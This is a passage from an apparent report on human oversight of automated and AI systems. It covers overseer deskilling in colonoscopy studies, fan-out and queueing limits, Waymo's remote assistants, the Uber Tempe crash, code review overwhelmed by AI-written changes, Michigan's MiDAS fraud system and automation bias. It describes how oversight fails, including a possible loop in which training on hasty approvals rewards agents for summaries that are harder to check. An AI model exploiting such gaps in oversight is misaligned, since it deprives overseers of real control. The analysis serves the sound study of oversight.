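Lost awareness is easier to repair than lost skill. An engineer who has stopped following a software agent can catch up in a few minutes if the display is good, but one who no longer understands that kind of code needs weeks or months of practice. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with both, and summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that people who learn a task with AI from the beginning may never acquire the basic skills. Deskilling would then compound the effect of reduced hiring, since even the beginners whom firms still hire may not become experts.

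Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the loss could reinforce itself. Developers often train agents on people's reactions to them, and may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. When tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries without checking the work behind them, training on those approvals favours more such summaries, which make checking harder still. They call this a potential feedback loop and do not present a case where anyone has observed it from start to finish.

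*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, makes much the same argument about office work. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and at some point loses the instinct for noticing that a clause is missing. It also claims that in many organisations the overseer could no longer do the job without AI, but gives no data.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

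Some of the best data on deskilling come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies did worse without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the study's design and results. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after.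 The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Deskilling is only one possible explanation. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The review mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only correct for recorded differences.

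*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas because the national registry records polyps of that size.

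| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Share of examinations with | an adenoma | a polyp of 5 mm or more | a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors hardly changed, but the inexperienced ones found more polyps while the software was on. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but most of the difference disappears once the analysis allows for which doctors did the examinations. Those with high detection rates did most of the examinations in the last phase, while three of the others did 25 or fewer. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

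However, the trial included only six experienced doctors, so it could have missed a real loss. The confidence interval for their change includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The trial also ran its phases in a fixed order, so it shares some of the Polish study's weakness. For example, more of the patients in the last phase had symptoms.

Both results could also be correct. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during months when they were also using the software, whereas the Norwegian doctors stopped using it completely and then worked unaided for some time. Neither study tested this, but doctors who expect the software to mark polyps may search less carefully on days when it is off, then search carefully again once it is gone. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, and much easier to reverse.

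Neither study tested oversight itself. The doctors searched for polyps unaided, and nobody measured how often they noticed polyps that the software missed while it was running. The two abilities are surely related, since a doctor who cannot find a polyp alone is unlikely to notice when the software misses it.

The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite from outside medicine is less direct. In one of their sources, people writing essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions while they wrote than people writing without one. This suggests that they were doing less of the thinking, but it doesn't show whether they could still write a good essay without help. Another source describes experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That is poor oversight, but a busy programmer might do the same without having lost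 any skill.

### Whether overseers need the skills they lose

People have always dropped skills that a tool made unnecessary, and overseers may not need every skill they lose. The World Economic Forum article proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. For some jobs, that standard is too strict. A programmer who has forgotten a language's exact commands can look them up, and may still see at once that an agent's design will fail when two customers order the same item.

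For other jobs the test is about right. A radiologist has to read the scan to catch a bleed that the CT tool missed, and reading scans is the skill the tool replaces. Taking over after a failure also requires someone who can do the whole task. So whether deskilling harms oversight depends on how much the ability to judge the work overlaps with the ability to do it. Experiments on how expertise affects error detection bear on this directly, unlike the colonoscopy studies.

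Skill at the task may also stop being enough for oversight. The World Economic Forum article cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts answer about 65% correctly and the leading model about 94%. Even an expert in full practice would miss many of that model's mistakes and sometimes "correct" its right answers. The article treats the model's lead as a reason to keep experts in practice, but it is at least as good a reason to look for ways to check answers that do not depend on one person knowing them.

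Mitchell and colleagues consider the more general objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. The first point is persuasive about workload, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the lost skills are ones an overseer needs. The speed of change means that people could adapt either better or worse than predicted.

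### Practice without AI

The most direct remedy for deskilling is to do some of the work by hand. The World Economic Forum article notes that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that employers should require similar practice of knowledge workers instead of relying on their good intentions. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who oversee agents, and also suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of a task.

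The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that a little practice is enough. Its doctors still did about 34 unaided examinations each in the three months after the software arrived, yet their detection rate fell. If the software caused that fall, either 34 examinations were too few or practice alone doesn't cure the problem. The Norwegian doctors, who went back to unaided work altogether, showed no clear loss. Nobody seems to have established how many hours of practice a week an overseer would need.

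Practising without AI also takes up some of the time that AI saves the employer, and sometimes the customer or patient gets a worse service. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients out of every hundred while using the software than they had before. Switching it off so that they could practise would mean missing some of those polyps. Radiologists could avoid the problem by practising on old scans for which the diagnosis is already certain, and programmers could work on copies of a system that no customer uses. It is harder to see an equivalent for jobs that depend on live conversations.

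### Supports for the people who watch

Mitchell and colleagues include practice in a longer list drawn from research on automation, psychology and computer interface design. They divide the responsibility between an agent's developers and the organisations that use it.

Developers can make the overseer think before approving. The software might require the overseer to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not become the starting point. At an important step, it might prompt the overseer to state what evidence would change their mind, or block a consequential action until the overseer has verified it. Developers can also reduce the number of approval requests. An agent with clear limits on what it may do alone can complete a whole unit of work. A program can then check whatever needs no human judgement before the agent presents all the changes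 together.

Organisations can schedule breaks and divide long tasks among several people. They can choose overseers who know the work, stop rewarding them for how much they approve, and make sure they do not personally benefit when the agent's output is approved. Article 26 of the AI Act covers part of this. Training can teach people which errors to expect and how to notice when their own attention is failing.

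One of the most useful proposals is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses several may need a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors would also measure oversight skill directly, which the employment figures and the colonoscopy studies do not. If employers repeated the test on the same people every few months, they could see whether the skill was declining, and how fast.

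Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. Overseers who know about planted errors might also learn to look for those and neglect other errors. People may dislike the added friction too, because early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that let them rely too heavily on the machine.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. It offers a list of promising measures, not a tested programme, and calls for research to evaluate them. Most of the measures address attention and fatigue, which affect a skilled overseer as much as an unskilled one. Only a few, mainly practice, rotation and training, would preserve skill over the years, and none would make a firm hire more beginners.

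### A reserve of workers, and AI as a teacher

Price's proposal at RAND comes closer to addressing the shortage of beginners. Price expects state and federal governments to need programmes that train people, preserve knowledge and maintain skills in essential occupations, and compares this to building a reserve force. The argument does not depend on any forecast about AI. If automation succeeds, the government will have paid for some training it did not need, but if automation comes late or fails in a crisis, there will still be people who can do the work.

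The commentary's main example is COBOL, an old programming language that many US government systems still use. Introductory courses rarely teach it because people have considered it obsolete for decades. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running. Believing that a skill is obsolete can thus cut off the supply of people who have it while they are still needed. The example also suggests that some skills remain useful in an emergency after years of disuse. But nobody planned for retired experts to serve as a reserve, and they will eventually be unavailable.

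A reserve would be more useful for handover than for everyday oversight. Former radiologists could help to read scans if the CT tool failed across the country, but they would not be there to notice when it missed a single bleed on an ordinary day. To catch those errors, hospitals need a steady supply of new radiologists who have learned to read scans themselves.

AI might help to train skilled overseers. Pedersen and colleagues expected polyp-detection software to train doctors, who would then keep finding more polyps after it was removed. Instead, the inexperienced doctors lost most of their gain. This is a reason not to assume that people learn from a tool just by using it, although this software wasn't designed to teach. It marked the polyp while the doctor was still looking, so the doctor did not have to commit to an answer first.

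Such a tool could teach trainees more if they had to record their own finding before seeing the software's, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for overseers. Trainees would then get immediate feedback on every case, which few senior doctors have time to give. They would also see where the software was wrong, if someone more experienced was still there to point it out.

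## How many systems one person can supervise

Even a fully trained overseer can attend to only one thing at a time. For an employer with too few overseers, it is easier to assign each one more systems than to leave some systems unsupervised, because every system then still has a named overseer. But each system gets less attention as a result. How many systems one person can supervise depends on whether they answer calls for help, watch for trouble or check finished work.

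### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers use the word fan-out for the number of systems one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time.) The formula is:

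Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the operator can run ten such robots, with one getting help while the other nine work.

Real operators manage fewer, partly because ten robots fit into ten minutes only if each needs its minute of attention just as the operator finishes with the one before. Olsen and Goodrich add that an operator with many robots has to remember what each was doing, what it can do and which mode its controls are in. People can hold only a few such things in mind, so each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows. Adding robots also stops helping when there is no work left for them, such as when there are three robots but only two targets to reach.

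A more awkward problem is that a robot can seem to be performing well when it isn't, such as when it is moving quickly towards its target but heading into a dead end. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users frequently noticed such problems before the robot did and stepped in early. They had time to look, but an operator supervising as many robots as the formula allows would not, because every minute would go to a robot that already needed help.

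Greater autonomy does not necessarily raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic, which take so long to write that the operator gains nothing. Checking a software agent's work may create the same problem. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its changes take 5 minutes to check, the formula gives a fan-out of five. The fan-out is still five if the agent works for two hours and its changes take half an hour to check.

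Researchers have kept refining the model. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the time a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command, because a person may not want to ignore a robot even when it can carry on alone. Crandall and Cummings (2007) study one operator with several identical robots that work on independent tasks. Software agents that edit the same program don't fit this simpler case, because one agent's change can break another's. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reported a model that predicts fan-out more accurately than the usual ones based on neglect time.

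### Requests that have to wait

The fan-out formula does not account for how long a robot waits for help, which matters a great deal for a car stopped in a traffic lane. Suppose each driverless vehicle in a fleet requests help once an hour, at random, and an operator needs three minutes per request. The formula gives a limit of 60 ÷ 3 + 1 = 21 vehicles.

With 10 vehicles, requests take up 30 minutes of each hour, so the operator's utilisation (the share of working time that requests and alerts take up) is 50%. In the simplest standard model of a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the mean wait before the operator starts on a request is:

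Mean wait = time per request × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 10 vehicles, utilisation is 50% and the mean wait is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 3 minutes. With 16 vehicles, utilisation is 80% and the mean wait is 3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 12 minutes. Adding 60% more vehicles therefore quadruples the mean wait. At 16 vehicles, about one request in nine waits more than half an hour.

Suppose the employer can't find a skilled operator and hires someone who needs six minutes per request. Requests from ten vehicles then fill the whole hour. When requests arrive close together, they create a backlog that the operator has no free time to clear, so in this model the queue grows without limit, just as it would if there were too few operators.

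The M/M/1 model is too pessimistic in assuming that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many vehicles are stuck, because a vehicle that is already waiting does not send another request. The last column of the table corrects for this.

| Operators | Vehicles | Minutes per request | Utilisation in the simple model | Mean wait in the simple model | Mean wait if stopped vehicles do not ask again |
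|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 50% | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 80% | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | 10 minutes |
| 2, sharing one queue | 32 | 3 | 80% | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Even with the correction, about two of the unskilled operator's ten vehicles are standing still at any moment. In the last row, two operators who share a queue do better than two who each look after their own 16 vehicles, because one can help when the other is busy.

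The other simplifications mostly make the results too optimistic. The model's operators never take a break, tire, or lose time switching between vehicles. Requests for help are independent in the model, but a power cut that turns off the traffic lights could make all the vehicles request help at the same time. If ten vehicles requested help from one operator at once, the last would wait 27 minutes. The model also assumes that a vehicle always detects when it needs help.

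Each operator in the table is a post, and filling one post day and night takes about five full-time employees. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee who works 40 hours a week and loses seven weeks a year to holidays, illness and training works about 1,800 of them.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported that as of 17 February it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although some of the fleet is presumably parked or charging at any moment. By the arithmetic above, keeping 70 agents on duty takes about 350 employees, while putting a driver in each of the 3,000 cars around the clock would take about 15,000.

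The same page makes it possible to estimate how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's vehicles provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents did nothing but answer requests, they would have less than two minutes per ride on average.

Whether one agent can comfortably handle 43 vehicles depends on how often the cars need help. If a request took three minutes, and Waymo wanted its agents busy only half the time, each car could request help about once every four hours. According to The Verge, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it keeps detailed records of these requests but declined to give a number per mile, calling it "not material". Outsiders need that number to judge how close the agents are to overload.

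Senator Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with questions about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" and asked federal safety officials to investigate. In a report on the companies' replies, his office argues that a vehicle with nobody inside needs far stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a human driver as backup.

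The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its remote agents advise the cars but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". The agents work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that deals with crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, at about 2 mph, and at the time it had done this only in training. Aurora, a truck company with a similar arrangement, says in a reply published by Senator Markey's office that its trucks follow a specialist's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

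At a ratio of 43 cars to one agent, the cars drive themselves and the agent helps when a car requests it, rather than watching all 43. Agents can do little about mistakes the software makes with high confidence, because those don't trigger a request. The ratio is possible only because Waymo relies on the software to detect most errors. The job doesn't seem to require scarce expertise. Waymo requires its agents to have a driving licence and a clean record, among other checks, so a company that needed more agents could probably hire them.

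### Watching for trouble

Some overseers have to notice problems that the system doesn't report. They are limited by how long they can keep paying attention when almost nothing happens, rather than by the number of requests.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarised research on automation complacency in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Psychologists use the term when people monitor an automated system less carefully than the task requires. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and accident investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect fewer failures when failures are rare, so their monitoring gets worse as the system becomes more reliable. The NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation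 for failures.

Estimates of how long attention lasts are rougher. The University of York blog post *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* reports that car industry experts and cognitive psychologists think someone in "monitoring mode" can concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes at most. This figure comes from conversations, not from an experiment, and the true limit must vary with the task. But if it is even roughly right, ordinary shifts are far too long for continuous monitoring. An employer who alternated half an hour of monitoring with half an hour of other work would need two people on duty for each post, and so about ten employees to fill it around the clock.

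Adding systems can make it harder or easier to stay attentive. An overseer with one very reliable system has almost nothing to do, while an overseer with twenty has more events to keep them alert but checks each system less often. The best number for attention may therefore be greater than one, though still well below the fan-out limit. Even an alert overseer may be unable to tell a wrong output from a right one.

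### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB reviewed this research because a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then gave the cars a tablet that made note-taking easier and assigned both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that this let it increase the number of test vehicles. Uber could reduce the staff in each car without dismissing anyone, because it spread the same kind of employee over more cars.

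The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised a person. It kept changing its classification of the object between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and after each change it ignored the object's earlier positions, so it could not predict the path. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber's engineers had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the emergency to the operator. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because it was designed not to do so just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking, which could have interfered with Uber's radar.

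The operator was looking down at a phone, which streamed a video throughout the trip, and spent nearly a third of the journey looking towards it. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

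The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, within the York estimate of how long people can concentrate. The video ran from the start, so the operator's attention did not slowly fade. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included practice with dummies that imitated people crossing the road, and the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors.

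The NTSB found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. That extra work does not explain this crash, because according to the tablet's records the operator was not using it at the time. The NTSB argued more convincingly that a second person might have seen the danger, and that their presence might have reminded the operator of the job. Few employees would stream a video for a whole trip with a colleague in the next seat. Still, nobody can show that a second operator would have prevented the death, and two overseers can each leave a problem to the other.

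Attention was also short among the operators' supervisors. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators, or about one for every 16. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used them to identify 18 operators who had broken the rule against phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber said it usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

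When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a required break after two hours instead of the previous four and a half. Two hours is still several times longer than the York experts think a person can concentrate, so the chime probably helps more than the time limits.

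### Who gets the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. According to MIT Technology Review, a year after the crash Uber was free of criminal liability, but the operator could still be charged with vehicular manslaughter.

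*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern that helps to explain this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over a technology takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish finds this pattern in several high-profile accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France Airbus in 2009.

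The operator in Tempe had some control, since looking at the road would probably have been enough to prevent the crash, and Uber's rules forbade phones. But Elish's argument does not depend on the operator being innocent. Uber decided how many people sat in the car, when the system would brake, whether the factory-fitted braking system stayed enabled and how often anyone checked the recordings. The operator decided none of this and had a few seconds to make up for it. The operator had the least control over how the car worked but was the easiest to blame because they were closest to the crash.

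Blame of this kind can hide a shortage of overseers. If an employer attributes each failure to one person's carelessness, it has no reason to ask whether that person had too much to watch. Blame may also make the shortage worse, because fewer people will accept a job at a given salary if they expect to be blamed for things they can't control.

### Checking finished work

An overseer who checks work after a system has finished it can let the work wait. If there is too much to check, either a backlog builds up or the overseer spends less time on each item. Spending less time per item raises fan-out in Olsen and Goodrich's formula, which does not measure whether shorter checks still catch problems.

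*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product, rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

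The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
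| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and they approved most of the extra work quickly. Good code may need no comment, but it seems unlikely that the need for comments fell by half just as the reviewers' load doubled. Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes, so some of the overload caused delays.

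In the study by He and colleagues, quality showed no sign of the collapse that a simple view of oversight would predict. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, a rough measure of mistakes, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than with a new feature.

This may be because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, because human review never caught much, or because the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues stress that their measures miss service failures, code that becomes harder to maintain, and defects that nobody has fixed yet. They interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is fair. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Still, the result shows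 that halving the share of work that gets a written human comment need not cause visible harm within a year, at least where other checks take over and the company can undo a bad change.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that the amount of review depends heavily on how people use AI. It examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor a suitable weight, so a few heavy users may account for it.

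The review rate was far lower, below 30%, for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. This group most closely resembles the overstretched overseer. However, its review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI-written pull requests. Part of the difference therefore comes from how these people already worked, and the fall of 20 points or more since then is the better estimate of what changed as they took up agents.

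### Michigan's fraud system

A software company can reverse a bad change in minutes, but the people whom Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused of fraud waited years for the mistake to be corrected. In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that checked benefit claims for discrepancies and could issue a finding of fraud without human approval. The state could then take money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds.

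The agency had cut its staff the year before. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, reported that the layoffs would leave about 800 people, a cut of roughly a third. The official explanation was that unemployment had fallen, so the agency needed fewer extra employees paid from federal funds. Later accounts treat the cuts as part of the savings the state wanted from the new computer system. Both may be true, but the layoffs alone do not show that the state replaced fraud investigators with software. The agency was already overloaded. In August 2012, staff answered fewer than a tenth of the more than one million calls to its customer service lines.

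MiDAS then produced far more cases. According to figures in Bridge Magazine, the agency recorded 10,535 fraud cases in 2012, 7,164 in 2013 and 23,385 in 2014. If staffing stayed at about 800, there were more than three times as many fraud cases per employee in 2014 as before the layoffs.

Many of the errors were simple. Bridge Magazine describes an electrician who earned about $9,400 in the first weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits. The system spread those earnings over all 13 weeks, so the electrician appeared to have been working while on benefits. According to a lawsuit, anyone who looked at the file could easily have seen the mistake. But when the electrician went to the agency's office three times, with pay stubs and a layoff notice, staff only handed over a form. A law professor recalled that agency employees had warned of a problem with the computer's decisions in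 2014, to no effect. Adding staff who had no power to reverse a finding would not have helped this claimant much.

Reports about MiDAS often quote an error rate of 93%. The figure comes from a first review, which by the account of the Associated Press (2017) covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The final review was larger and allows a useful comparison. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports these results for people who had not appealed:

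| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

According to the state, in most of the reversed cases the computer had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, because the person had not intended to cheat. The distinction mattered to claimants because Michigan's penalty for fraud was typically four times the amount owed. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants.

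Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. The State of Michigan's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) states that trained staff now investigate and decide every case, and contact the claimant or employer when they need more information.

The table gives some support to that change, since findings that had also gone to an investigator were wrong about half as often. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and it may have referred the more suspicious ones, where a finding of fraud was more likely to be correct. Even after a referral, 44% of the findings were wrong. The investigators may have had too little time or trusted the computer too much. More investigators would have allowed more time for each case, but that only helps if the investigator can recognise a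 wrong finding.

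## How gaps in knowledge lead overseers to miss errors

An overseer with enough time for a case can still judge it wrongly. Judging well requires both the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and the willingness to act on a suspicion. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate that ability from that willingness, and the theory also helps explain why a small gap in knowledge can cause many missed errors.

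### Sensitivity and threshold

Each output looks more or less wrong to the overseer. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but some wrong outputs look fine and some correct ones look odd. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An overseer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The threshold is how wrong an output has to look before the overseer steps in.

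Knowledge improves overseers' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, which signal detection theory measures as d′. A memo telling staff to be more careful may only lower their threshold for stopping an output, so that they stop more good outputs along with more bad ones.

If both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, then:

Share of good outputs wrongly stopped = Φ(−c)

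Share of errors caught = Φ(d′ − c)

Here c is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average good output, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and the overseer wrongly stops 5% of the 980 good ones. That is 49 outputs and puts the threshold at 1.645. An overseer with a d′ of 2 catches Φ(0.355) of the errors, or 64%. One with a d′ of 1 catches Φ(−0.645), or 26%. The weaker overseer can catch as many as the stronger one only by lowering the threshold to 0.645:

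| Overseer | Good outputs wrongly stopped | Errors caught, out of 20 | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 49 | 13 | 21% |
| d′ = 1, same threshold | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| d′ = 1, lower threshold | 254 | 13 | 5% |

In the last row, the overseer stops more than a quarter of the system's outputs. If each stop takes five minutes to investigate, the stronger overseer spends about 5 hours on them and the weaker one about 22. Employers can therefore partly make up for missing knowledge with more staff time, but those short of experts are often short of staff time too.

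### Why rare errors are harder to catch

If engineers improve the system until only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the overseers keep the original threshold, the stronger overseer still stops about 50 good outputs but catches only one error. About one stop in 40 is then justified, compared with about one in 100 for the weaker overseer.

People whose interventions are nearly always mistaken will be tempted to intervene less, and up to a point they are right. The threshold that does the least total harm is:

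Best threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ d′

To find β, take the number of good outputs for each wrong one and divide it by how many times worse it is to miss an error than to stop a good output. If missing an error is 50 times worse, overseers who use their best threshold catch these shares of the errors:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 70% |
| 2 | 44% | 4% |

The first row is higher than in the earlier example because errors this harmful justify stopping more good outputs. Once errors are rare, the weaker overseer does best by approving almost everything. So a very high approval rate may mean that an overseer adds almost nothing, but it doesn't prove that the overseer is lazy.

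Real overseers set their threshold by how often they find errors, perhaps without noticing, rather than by calculation. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises this concern about software that sorts mammograms by expected risk, because radiologists who see more cancers than usual may subconsciously change their threshold. People also pay less attention when errors are rare, as the NTSB's review found, and an overseer who looks less carefully has a lower d′.

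### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best experiments on automation bias, because researchers can show doctors scans whose correct reading the researchers already know. The AI in these experiments only gives advice, but the doctors, like many overseers, must notice when its output is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for grading mammogram findings. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

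*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used real software that looks for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine readers rated 20 scans with and without it. The software marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm on some scans, and the researchers recorded how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable.

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to diagnose ruptures of a knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read the scans once with AI and once without it, two weeks apart and in random order. Nine of the clinicians were specialists in sports medicine, 16 were training in it, and 15 were orthopaedic doctors without that training.

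| | Least expert | Middle group | Most expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, with a right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, with a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans with a false AI finding rated unremarkable, read without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same scans rated unremarkable, read with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
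| Knee scans diagnosed correctly without AI | 79.0% | 89.8% | 96.5% |
| Knee scans diagnosed correctly with AI | 95.5% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
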